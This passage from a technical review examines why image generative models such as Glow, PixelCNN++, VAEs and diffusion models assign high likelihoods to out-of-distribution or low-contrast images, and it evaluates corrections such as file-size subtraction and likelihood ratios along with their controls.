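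The geometric explanation is compatible with either a correct or an incorrect model. Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that house numbers probably never occur in the true distribution, so a model is wrong to give them positive density. But Kamkari and colleagues think this error is confined to a region of negligible probability in an otherwise good model, and they reject poor overall fit as the cause.

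### ImageNet log-probabilities do not concentrate

The energy network that Guth and colleagues trained in 2025 provides a way to check these explanations. The densities it assigns to the 50,000 ImageNet test images span 34.4 decibels per dimension. Each image has 4,096 pixels, so the density of the most probable image is about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times that of the least probable.

Neither a Gaussian nor any other model whose log-probability is a sum of many independent components can produce such a range. The distribution of log-probabilities is also lopsided, with a long tail of highly probable images. It closely follows a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the largest of many random values rather than their sum. CelebA and CIFAR-10 showed the same general pattern.

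This weakens the thin-shell version of the typical-set argument. If photographs behaved like Gaussian samples, nearly all would have the same log-likelihood, and an image with a different value would be suspect. Wang and colleagues had already warned that the known proofs of such concentration cover only special classes of distribution, which don't describe photographs in general. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses a thin shell to explain high likelihoods, although it notes that its detector's expected value on the Gaussian shell may not hold for other data.

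The wide spread in likelihood also makes the effect of fading hard to detect. If the likelihoods follow a Gumbel distribution, a range of 34.4 decibels among 50,000 images implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 decibels. Reducing contrast to 80% raises the likelihood under a Gaussian by about 0.8 decibels, only a quarter of that standard deviation. A typicality test with a 99% threshold would need about a hundred faded photographs per batch to flag half of the batches.

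The batch version of the argument still holds, because the average log-likelihood of many independent images still settles near a fixed value. The more basic point that density is not probability also holds. Guth and colleagues note that images of such different densities can appear in one dataset only if differences in volume almost cancel the differences in density, so the lowest-density images must come from an enormously larger region than the highest-density ones.

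Their measurements of local dimension support this. They define the effective dimension of an image x at noise variance t as

d_eff(x, t) = (average squared error in recovering x from noised copies) / t

A good denoiser removes noise in the directions in which images don't vary and leaves it in the others, so each direction in which images vary adds about one to the estimated dimension. For noise variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², with pixel values from 0 to 1, the estimates for different images covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Probable images, such as those of small objects on blank backgrounds, had low dimensions, and densely textured ones had nearly full dimension.

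The link between high density and low dimension agrees with Kamkari and colleagues' findings but shows a weakness in their detector. Genuine photographs can also have high density and low dimension, and Guth and colleagues conclude that the probability around them is of the same order as around textured photographs. A detector that rejects every low-dimensional image would reject some of these photographs. The dimension also depends on the noise level, so a single number per image does not fully describe it.

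All of this assumes that the network's energies are roughly right. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data agreed closely, but they could share a bias. That bias would have to be very large to turn a Gaussian spread of 0.05 decibels into a range of 34 decibels. Rounding pixel values also makes the dimensions unreliable for noise variances below about 10⁻⁵.

### Reading a contrast test

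On the typical-set explanation, a higher likelihood for faded photographs doesn't mean that the model generates them more often. A tester can check how often it does by generating several thousand images and comparing their contrast with that of the training photographs. If the two distributions match, the model assigns low-contrast images about the right total probability, even if a single faded image has a very high density. If the model generates too many faded images, it has an error that comparing likelihoods might not reveal.

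Parameterization affects the size of the shift, and even its sign, since a different encoding of the same pictures can change both. The tester can remove this dependence by subtracting the shift under a reference density, such as the fitted Gaussian:

[log p(x′) − log p(x)] − [log g(x′) − log g(x)]

Here x′ is the faded image, p is the model and g is the reference. The stretching factors cancel at each image, but only if the tester converts the density g along with the pixels. Fitting a new Gaussian to the re-encoded images instead would give a different reference.

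The geometric explanation suggests measuring the effective dimension of both images in each pair, but fading lowers the dimension at a fixed noise level even for a correct model. If all contrast levels were equally common on a logarithmic scale, an image faded by a factor a, with noise variance a²t, would be a scaled copy of the original with noise variance t, and the two would have the same dimension. The log-probability would then rise by D log(1/a), the maximum for a correct model. The tester should therefore compare dimensions at these matched noise levels. A much lower dimension for the faded image would suggest that the model confines faded images to an unusually thin region.

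It is harder to show that a model misestimates the likelihood of low-contrast images than of house numbers. Haze and flat lighting produce real low-contrast photographs, so the argument that the true density is zero doesn't apply to mildly faded images. That argument is more plausible when software fades an image so much that only a few grey levels and almost no sensor noise remain.

The tester can measure the error directly by repeating the known-truth experiment with contrast as the alteration. The tester treats a trained flow as the true distribution, trains the model under test on its samples, and then reduces the contrast of new samples from the flow. The flow gives the correct likelihood shift between each sample and its reduced-contrast version, and any difference from the tested model's shift is estimation error. The two models should have different architectures, since a model of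 the same design might learn the flow's distribution unusually well. Even then, the result applies only to the flow's images, which may be easier to learn than photographs.

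## Removing the effect of low-level statistics from the score

Low-level statistics contribute so much to an image's likelihood that several groups have tried to remove their contribution. Most wanted a better detector of out-of-distribution images, so they report AUROCs for telling one dataset from another. A tester can apply the same corrections to altered images, but has to find out whether a corrected score works because of what the model learned or because of information the correction added.

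### Subtracting the compressed file size

A lossless compressor such as PNG turns plain images into small files and textured ones into large files. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used file size to measure complexity. They compared the compressed file sizes of images from 12 datasets, ranging from constant colours to random pixels, with the images' likelihoods under models trained on CIFAR-10. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor.

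They also took images of random pixels and replaced each 2×2 block with its average, then did the same with larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The likelihood under Glow rose as the blocks grew. Averaging also lowers contrast (averaging over 2×2 blocks halves the standard deviation), so this experiment changes two low-level properties at once.

Their correction subtracts the file size from the negative log-likelihood:

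S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

L(x) is the file size in bits divided by D, so both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher S means the image is more likely to be foreign.

Every lossless compressor corresponds to a probability distribution c, in which an image that takes n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. S therefore compares the trained model with a general-purpose one. By the same decomposition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used, the average of S over any dataset Q is

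[KL(Q‖p) − KL(Q‖c)] / D

with the divergences in bits. The entropy of Q cancels, which is the purpose of the correction. The remainder depends on the compressor as well as the model. If the compressor handles a foreign dataset badly, S falls and the foreign images look normal.

This table shows AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, a more modern format than PNG, as the compressor.

| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
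|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the result for house numbers and improves most of the others. It does much less for CIFAR-100, whose low-level statistics are similar to those of CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the CIFAR-10 *training* images, so even unseen CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 with Glow. That is the baseline for Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100, not 0.5. For PixelCNN++ the comparison is 0.535 against 0.514, which leaves almost nothing. (CIFAR-100 also contains some animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so a perfect semantic detector would not reach 1 either.)

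The corrected AUROC depends heavily on the compressor. For Glow on SVHN, it was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, JPEG2000 was the worst of the three at 0.493, while FLIF reached 0.997.

*Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) found images whose file size is a poor guide to their likelihood. Images of a single colour all compress to about the same size, but their log-likelihoods under a PixelCNN++ ranged from about −20,000 to 0, depending on the colour. For repeating colour patterns, file size varied by a factor of about 100 with little change in likelihood.

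The correction can also spoil a detector that already worked. Kim and Yoon trained a Glow on SVHN, and its raw likelihood separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.992. Subtracting the PNG file size reduced the AUROC to 0.527. Given the formula, a likely reason is that PNG wastes more bits on textured photographs than on house numbers, which lowers S for the photographs.

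In a perturbation test, the corrected paired difference is the change in −log₂ p(x)/D minus the change in L(x). This correction is suitable for large alterations such as blurring, but it is a poor choice for a flipped mouth, because the semantic effect may be only a few bits and file sizes change in steps of 8 bits.

### Dividing by the likelihood of a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second generative model. They assume that an image consists of a background part and a semantic part, generated independently, so that its likelihood is the product of two factors. If a second model has learned the background equally well but not the semantic part, dividing by its likelihood cancels the background:

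LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the ordinary model and p₀ the background model. A low ratio marks an image as foreign.

The background model p₀ has the same architecture as the main model and is trained on the same images, except that each pixel value is replaced, with probability μ, by a random different value. Values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked in most experiments. The corruption should destroy objects while preserving general statistics such as the amount of empty background. Some experiments also penalized large network weights, which keeps the background model from learning too much detail.

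With a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.089 to 0.973 with corruption alone, and to 0.994 when the weight penalty was added. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931, and the penalty made no difference.

Two observations support their explanation for the clothing images. The share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-likelihood at 0.85. Maps of each pixel's contribution also showed that the likelihood came mostly from the empty background, while the ratio came mostly from the garment or digit.

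The ratio still reflects more than an image's meaning. A background model with μ = 0.1 is trained on images containing random pixel values, so it gives even a very unlikely value a probability of about 0.1/255, which is a negative log-likelihood of about 11 bits. The ordinary model can give the same pixel a far lower probability, so unexpected pixels lower the ratio whether they belong to an impossible object or an unusual texture. Among genuine clothing images, those with rare patterns, such as striped dresses, had the lowest ratios.

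Ren and colleagues chose μ and the weight penalty using other foreign images (NotMNIST letters for the clothing model and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the photograph model). This is fairer than tuning on the test images, but the result still depends on having suitable examples. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) found no corruption that worked on every dataset it tried. Umapathi and colleagues got much worse results with a simpler PixelCNN++ and concluded that the method depends on the architecture. When Kim and Yoon trained a Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.081 to 0.848, but with the datasets swapped it lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to 0.108.

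### Correcting intensity and contrast in VAEs

In VAEs, the decoder adds another bias. For each pixel, it outputs a probability distribution over possible values, and some types of distribution favour certain values even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) calculates this bias and subtracts it.

The Bernoulli distribution gives the simplest example. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perfectly reconstructed image has a reconstruction term of

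Σ [xᵢ log xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − xᵢ)]

A black or white pixel contributes 0 and a mid-grey pixel contributes −0.69 nats. For a 32×32 greyscale image, a uniform black picture therefore beats a uniform grey one by about 710 nats, although the decoder has reproduced both exactly. The corrected score is

log p_c(x) = log p(x) − log p(x | perfect reconstruction)

Most of the experiments use the continuous Bernoulli distribution, a version of the Bernoulli designed for continuous pixel values. For this distribution, a numerical search finds the decoder setting that reproduces each pixel value.

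A decoder that outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 values also has this bias in practice, although it should not. Its predictions spread out around mid-grey and concentrate at black and white, because they cannot extend below 0 or above 255. To correct for this, the program uses the training images to calculate, for each pixel value, the average probability that the decoder gives that value where it is correct. It then subtracts the logarithms of these averages when it scores a new image.

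The second step stretches the contrast of every image, in training and in testing:

xᵢ → (xᵢ − P₅) / (P₉₅ − P₅), clipped to between 0 and 1

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the image's pixel values. Before this step, the continuous Bernoulli decoder assigned higher likelihood to high-contrast images, while the 256-value decoder assigned higher likelihood to low-contrast ones because it reconstructed them better. Likelihood therefore usually rises at low contrast, but not in every VAE.

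For a VAE trained on CelebA, the AUROCs against four other sets of colour images ranged from 0.47 to 0.79 before the two corrections and from 0.85 to 0.88 afterwards. Contrast stretching was essential for colour photographs, and it helped even when applied only at test time. Varying the brightness and contrast of the training images instead brought no general improvement.

A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.37 and 0.66 even with both corrections. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the dataset has ten unrelated categories. VAEs trained on a single category, such as ships or frogs, did 6 to 20 points better on average, but still not as well as those trained on faces or cars.

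They suggest that a VAE learns where features lie relative to the edges of the picture. Shifting traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, with the part pushed off one side reappearing on the other, lowered their corrected likelihood. So did turning faces upside down and rotating cars by 90 degrees. A shifted traffic sign has the same meaning as before, so the corrected score measures layout as well as meaning. (The wrapped shift also adds a seam to the picture.)

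Contrast stretching removes the differences that a study of contrast needs to measure. If x′ = ax + b with a > 0, both percentiles change in the same way as the pixels, so x and x′ are identical after stretching, apart from clipping and rounding. The score then cannot respond to the contrast sweeps described earlier, and a flat response curve would result from the preprocessing rather than the model.

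### Subtracting the score of a rearranged copy

The 2023 follow-up by Umapathi and colleagues takes the correction from the image itself. It scores an image x, rearranges its pixels in several ways T₁, T₂ and so on, and adds up the differences:

score = Σₖ [log p(x) − log p(Tₖx)]

One version, called stirring, uses seven rotations and reflections. Another, called shaking, cuts the image into four quarters and uses all nine arrangements that leave no quarter in its original place. Both keep every pixel value and most local detail but disturb the relations between distant parts. This should barely lower the likelihood of images unlike the training data, because the model has not learned their layout. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CelebA, turning faces upside down consistently lowered their likelihood, while turning traffic signs upside down made almost no difference.

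Stirring gave an AUROC of about 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Part of that accuracy comes from a preliminary step that flags images whose raw likelihood is far from the usual range.

The method also works with other models, but less well. Averaged over pairs of colour datasets, stirring raised the AUROC by about 57% for PixelCNN++, 17% for Glow and 21% for VAEs, while shaking raised it by about 47%, 38% and 24%, respectively. The VAEs also needed the intensity and contrast corrections. Averaged over the two versions, the gain was largest for PixelCNN++ and smallest for VAEs. The group attributes this order to how much each model relies on neighbouring pixels. Replacing the 3×3 neighbourhood around a pixel with random values damaged the likelihood most in PixelCNN++ and least in the VAE.

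This comparison gives better evidence about the model than the earlier corrections because it uses no compressor or second network, so any difference between the two likelihoods must come from the model being tested. That difference need not be semantic, though. Outdoor photographs tend to be brighter at the top, so a multivariate Gaussian with the right mean image would also assign them lower likelihoods when they are turned upside down.

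The score doesn't completely remove the effect of contrast either. Under a Gaussian whose mean image is uniform grey, scaling the contrast by a multiplies each difference log p(x) − log p(Tₖx) by a². Fading a photograph with a = 0.8 therefore reduces its score to 64% of the original, which makes the photograph look more foreign although its content has not changed.

### File size and blur in diffusion models

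Diffusion models are just as sensitive to low-level statistics. In the blur experiment described earlier, on faces from the FFHQ dataset, Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring always raised the likelihood and that likelihood had a 97% correlation with compressed size. They also found that latent diffusion models, like pixel-based ones, give their highest likelihoods to unnatural images.

The direction of the blur effect is not a fault in itself. Suppose that the true distribution is a Gaussian with the same statistics everywhere in the frame, and that blurring multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency by a factor h between 0 and 1. By the same calculation as for contrast, a perfect model's average log-likelihood rises by

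½ Σ (1 − h²)

with one term for each of the D frequencies and colour components. This is never negative, and it approaches 0.72 bits per dimension under very strong blur.

The 97% correlation is high partly because most of the 1,344 images are blurred copies, which widen the range of both quantities. How much the copies raise it depends on how varied the original photographs are. If the originals' file sizes had a quarter of the spread of the whole set, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation among the originals would be 0.71. With a tenth of the spread, it would be 0.37.

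The same objection applies to the correlations of −0.90 to −0.96 that Serrà and colleagues found across datasets, because those datasets included constant colours and random pixels. A tester should report the correlation among unaltered photographs separately. The objection does not apply to the finding that blur raises the likelihood, because that test compares each photograph with its own blurred copies.

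*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's likelihood bound that come from low noise levels. This makes sense because heavy noise removes fine detail. The paper uses this sensitivity to build a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, which performed comparably to the best detectors based on other generative models.

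### Whether the signal came from the model or the correction

When a corrected score separates two datasets that the raw likelihood ranks in the wrong order, the correction may have uncovered a useful signal already in the likelihood, or it may have supplied the signal itself. Kim and Yoon's 2026 method, which changes an image's entropy before scoring it, shows how completely a signal supplied by the correction can account for a good result.

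Their method starts with a ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which converts each image into a list of features. The program finds the training image whose features are most similar and records the similarity λ, which is 1 for a perfect match. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

(1 − λ) × α

where α sets the overall strength, and the flow scores the noisy image. Unfamiliar images receive more noise, and noise lowers the likelihood.

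In the noise-only version, the flow receives the noise without the image. As long as stronger noise gets a lower likelihood, ranking images by this score is the same as ranking them by λ, apart from random variation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it should nearly match the AUROC of λ alone, and it does (0.994 and 0.995 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). The flow's score therefore reflects a number computed by ResNet. Scores built from a network's internal features can separate datasets well, but here the features came from ResNet rather than the flow.

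The table compares this method with the file-size correction. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Correction and model | Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Correction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size, Glow | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.923 | 0.950 |
| File size, PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| File size, Glow | CelebA | 0.621 | 0.586 | 0.863 |
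| File size, Glow | Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.931 |
| File size, Glow | Random pixels | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise scaled by similarity, residual flow | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Noise scaled by similarity, residual flow | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.989 | 0.983 |

"Correction alone" for file size means treating small files as foreign. Serrà and colleagues report the AUROC for treating large files as foreign, which was 0.077 for SVHN, and reversing the direction gives 0.923. (They label these file sizes as PNG, but the corrected scores beside them match their FLIF results, so the compressor is uncertain. With PNG, the corrected AUROC for SVHN was only 0.787, which would mean that adding the likelihood made the detector worse.)

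The well-known house-number result is therefore weak evidence about the models. Images of house numbers make smaller files than photographs, and a detector using only file size would be nearly as accurate as the corrected score, with PixelCNN++ adding 0.006 to the accuracy.

For faces and traffic signs, by contrast, neither the likelihood nor the file size is much use alone, but together they reach 0.863 for faces and 0.931 for traffic signs. The Glow model must therefore assign these images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs of the same file size. This information comes from the model, but it could still be low-level, because the datasets differ in colour, texture and how their images were brought to 32×32 pixels. The weak results for CIFAR-100, where such differences are smaller, suggest that much of the information is low-level.

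With similarity-scaled noise, the likelihood contributed nothing on either pair. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that their method does not beat λ alone, and they mainly compare it with the raw likelihood of the same flow. To test whether the flow could contribute, they drew λ at random from two overlapping distributions, so that λ alone had an AUROC of only about 0.76. The combined score then reached 0.816 for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. But the raw likelihood reaches 0.997 on that pair, so the experiment shows only that a flow can help where it already worked, and that the added noise hid most of the flow's signal.

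Kim and Yoon got a similar result when they corrupted handwritten MNIST digits in 15 ways and compared the combined score with λ alone. The combined score did better mainly on corruptions that change entropy, such as fog and brightness, and never by more than 0.01. For rotated, rescaled or shifted digits, λ alone did slightly better.

The study is also weaker evidence for the low-level interpretation than its conclusion suggests. Detecting SVHN after discarding the picture shows that the *detector* doesn't need the picture once ResNet has processed it. The flow's likelihood for a real picture could still contain semantic information. One of Kim and Yoon's measurements also shows that entropy is not the whole explanation. They fed pure Gaussian noise to several flows and recorded how strong it had to be before its likelihood fell below that of real images. The flow trained on CelebA behaved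 much more like the one trained on SVHN than like the one trained on CIFAR-10, although CelebA's entropy is comparable to CIFAR-10's. Kim and Yoon attribute the discrepancy to the KL term in the decomposition, which depends on what the model has learned.

### Controls for a corrected score

The most important control is to report the raw likelihood, the correction alone and the corrected score on the same images. If the correction alone does as well as the corrected score, the result is not evidence about the model. For a background ratio, the correction alone is the background model's likelihood with its sign reversed. For contrast stretching, a simple low-level measure of the stretched images, such as their file size, can replace the model's likelihood.

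Even if a corrected score outperforms both of its parts, the tester still needs to compare it with the score from a model that cannot represent objects. This can be a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the same training images, with the same correction applied to its likelihoods. Wang and colleagues detected SVHN well with the white noise test even when they used a Gaussian, so detecting these images of house numbers requires only means and covariances.

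Swapping the training and test datasets reveals whether a correction just pushes plain images toward "foreign". Chauhan and colleagues warn that a high AUROC on a difficult pair such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN may result from overcorrection, and the file-size and background corrections collapse on swapped pairs, which supports this. Every comparison should also include held-out images from the training source, since they show how much of an apparent detection is overfitting. The tester should choose the compressor, the corruption rate and the noise strength before looking at the foreign images.

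Altered images test the correction more directly. Mirroring photographs should cause no average shift in the score, before or after correction. Fading or blurring them should produce a corrected shift close to the Gaussian's under the same correction. If the corrected score is exactly zero for every faded image, the correction has probably erased the fading, as contrast stretching does.

The tester can also check whether the correction works image by image by shuffling the compressed file sizes among the images within each dataset. This keeps the difference between the datasets but breaks the link between each image and its own file size. If the AUROC barely changes, the correction is only adding a dataset-level difference. If it drops sharply, the model's score and the file size depend on the same details of each image, and the subtraction removes that shared part.

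A tester can avoid subtraction by sorting original and altered images into narrow bands of file size and contrast and comparing likelihoods only within each band. This discards many images, and images in the same band can still differ in other properties, but no compressor or second network contributes to the score.

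## Locating low-level and semantic information inside the model

Subtracting a file size or a background model's likelihood corrects the likelihood using a quantity computed outside the model. But the likelihood is a sum of terms, one for each layer or noise level, and some terms depend on the image's meaning more than others. Several groups have examined these terms separately or looked for semantic information elsewhere in the model.

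### How many bits a class label is worth

At 3.464 bits per dimension, the 2018 Glow needs about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The dataset has ten equally common classes, so naming an image's class takes at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total. Bayes' rule shows how much a label y can change the score:

log p(x | y) − log p(x) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

If p(y) is 0.1 and the model is certain of the right class, p(y | x) is 1, so the label improves the score by 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per dimension. A model could therefore classify every image correctly while its total likelihood followed texture and smoothness almost exactly.

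A label like "dog" leaves out much of what an image shows, such as the breed, the pose, the background and whether the shadow fits the animal. A description that answered a hundred independent yes-or-no questions would contain 100 bits, just under 1% of the total.

The 3.3-bit limit also applies only to increases in the score. If a model assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a photograph of a dog being a truck, the label "truck" lowers the score by about 27 bits. Implausible content can lower the score far more than a correct label raises it, so a perturbation test could still detect it.

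### Class information across noise levels

Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of a diffusion model's information concerns class and at which noise levels it enters. The total is the information the network supplies in turning pure noise into images. For a perfect network it equals the KL divergence between the images and the noise, which has two parts:

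Σ KL(p(xₖ) ‖ noise) + total correlation

The sum treats each pixel value separately. The total correlation measures how strongly the pixel values depend on one another, and it is very large for photographs because neighbouring pixels nearly determine each other.

To estimate the information about class, Premkumar compared the network's gradients with and without the label:

I = average of ∫ (σ²/2) ‖∇log p(xₛ | y) − ∇log p(xₛ)‖² ds

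Here s is the time since noising began, xₛ is the noised image and σ sets the rate of noising. Near s = 0, where the noise is faint, both gradients become very large because they pull the image toward the same fine structure. They largely cancel in the difference.

| Dataset | Total information (nats) | Estimated class information (nats) | Maximum class information (nats) | Maximum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
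| MNIST | 2,017.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,776.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 0.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64×64 pixels) | 29,586.2 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 0.02% |

The estimates indicate only the order of magnitude, because they are two to three times the theoretical maximum, which Premkumar attributes to imperfect learning. The CIFAR-10 share matches the earlier 0.03% by coincidence, since bits per dimension fall as images become more predictable, while the information needed to produce them from noise rises. The share should be even smaller for larger images, which add many correlated pixels but few classes.

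Most of the total enters at the lowest noise levels. To test whether class information does too, Premkumar paired a diffusion model with encoders that summarize each image in two short codes. The model used one code at noise times below a threshold τ and the other above it. Training used no labels. Premkumar then measured how much class information each code contained.

When τ was a tenth of the full noising time, the low-noise code contained almost no information about the class, while the high-noise code formed visible clusters by digit on MNIST. Raising τ moved class information from the high-noise code to the low-noise one. The classes therefore share most of their fine detail and differ in their medium and large features.

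The high-noise encoder had more layers and covered a wider area of the image, which could have given it an advantage. But the low-noise encoder was also capable of picking up class information, since it did so once τ was high enough. Premkumar acknowledges that a code can omit information, so the low noise levels may contain some class information that the code left out.

This experiment shows which noise levels contain class information that a denoiser can use. It doesn't show that an ordinary diffusion model would organize images by class, because the encoders and the diffusion model were trained together.

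Many training losses give low noise levels less weight than a likelihood bound does, so the same network can seem more sensitive to content when scored with its training loss than with the bound. Latent diffusion models reduce the emphasis on fine detail further by leaving much of it to a separate decoder. Agreement with human judgments also depends on the noise level, as the next section discusses.

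### What the layers of a flow predict

The architecture of a flow helps explain why local detail dominates its likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows built from coupling layers, which include Glow and its predecessor RealNVP. Each layer divides its input into two parts, leaves x_a unchanged, and transforms x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_a. Large values of s raise the volume term, but they also magnify y_b, which must stay small to be probable under the final Gaussian. With a large s, y_b stays small only if −t closely predicts x_b. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the layers can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

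In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so a layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted these predictions for a RealNVP trained on clothing and found that they were just as good for handwritten digits. The values of s were especially large in plain backgrounds, where predicting that a pixel surrounded by black is also black requires no knowledge of clothing.

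The group then made the layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but later layers predicted their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The network was trained on clothing, so it can't infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Instead, the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decodes it.

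Two changes to the design made these shortcuts harder to use. The first sent information through three layers before it could affect the part of the image it came from. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. A flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The second change gave each layer's internal network a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 values. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits without lowering that of clothing, but the flow trained on faces again scored house numbers slightly higher.

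These experiments show that the architecture affects which unfamiliar images get high likelihoods. The modified flows could still be separating clothing from digits by larger-scale shape and shading, without recognizing garments.

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found a similar effect when they replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. For a model trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81. However, the change made Glow a much worse density model of clothing, with its average score worsening from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension.

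### Splitting the likelihood by scale

Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested how much of Glow's likelihood a purely local calculation could reproduce. They subtracted from each pixel the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, looked up how common that difference was, and added the log-probabilities over the image. This sum had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Small Glow models trained on 8×8 patches reached 0.95.

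Another experiment separated images into waves of different frequencies, then combined the strengths of the waves in one image with their positions (phases) in another. The hybrid looks much more like the image that supplied the phases. Its likelihood, however, had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases. A greyscale Gaussian with the same statistics everywhere in the frame would behave this way too, because its density depends only on the strengths. The experiment is strong evidence that the total likelihood depends much more on the strengths than on the phases, although hybrids are unnatural images that the model never saw in training.

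The group then split log p(x) into a sum of three contributions, one from each stage of their Glow model. The stages output parts of the final vector at resolutions of 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, and each contributes its own Gaussian and volume terms.

When the flow was run backwards on the 4×4 part of one image combined with the finer parts of another, the 4×4 part determined which object appeared. Its contribution to the likelihood was also more specific to the training data than the total likelihood was. Across Glow models trained on different datasets, the total likelihoods had an average rank correlation of 0.99, while the 4×4 contributions had 0.26.

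This table shows AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| 16×16 | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| 8×8 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
| 4×4 | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

The 4×4 contribution detects house numbers well without a compressor or a second model, so the information must come from the flow. The finer contributions vary much more from image to image and overwhelm the 4×4 contribution in the total.

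CIFAR-100 is the better test of meaning, and an AUROC of 0.600 on it is only a small improvement. Coarse features also include a picture's overall colour and layout, which may account for much of the success with house numbers.

Schirrmeister and colleagues improved the flow's results by training it with a penalty for assigning high likelihoods to images from a collection of 80 million small photographs. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 under the total likelihood to 0.849. A Glow's likelihood can therefore capture much of the difference between the two datasets, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

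### Densities over features instead of pixels

Another approach is to measure the density of features that reflect an image's content. Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,792 features, and trained the flow model RealNVP on them. Flows trained on the features of house numbers (SVHN) or faces detected the other datasets almost perfectly, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.73.

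The semantic information in this experiment came from EfficientNet, which was trained on labelled photographs. The experiment shows that a flow can model semantic features when it is given them, but provides no evidence that a flow trained on pixels learns such features.

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, used features closer to the model itself. They worked with GANs, whose generator turns a random code z of 100 numbers into an image. Although a GAN doesn't report a density, one can be calculated for an image whose code is known:

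log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

J contains the derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the code. This density applies only to the thin surface of images that the generator can produce. To score other images, the group generated many samples, calculated their densities, and trained a second network to predict density from the image.

These pixel densities had the familiar bias. The highest values went mostly to handwritten digits when the GAN was trained on CIFAR-10, and to 1s when it was trained on digits, even if the training set contained no 1s. Krusinga and colleagues argued that the true density of images is itself hard to interpret, because it depends on distances between pixel values, so they didn't regard the bias as an estimation error.

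They then dropped the second term and trained a network to predict log p(z) alone. CIFAR-10 photographs now scored higher than digits. The highest-scoring photographs showed large, clear objects, and the lowest-scoring ones included a car with its hood open and aeroplanes against a green sky. The group concluded that these scores depend more on content than on smoothness.

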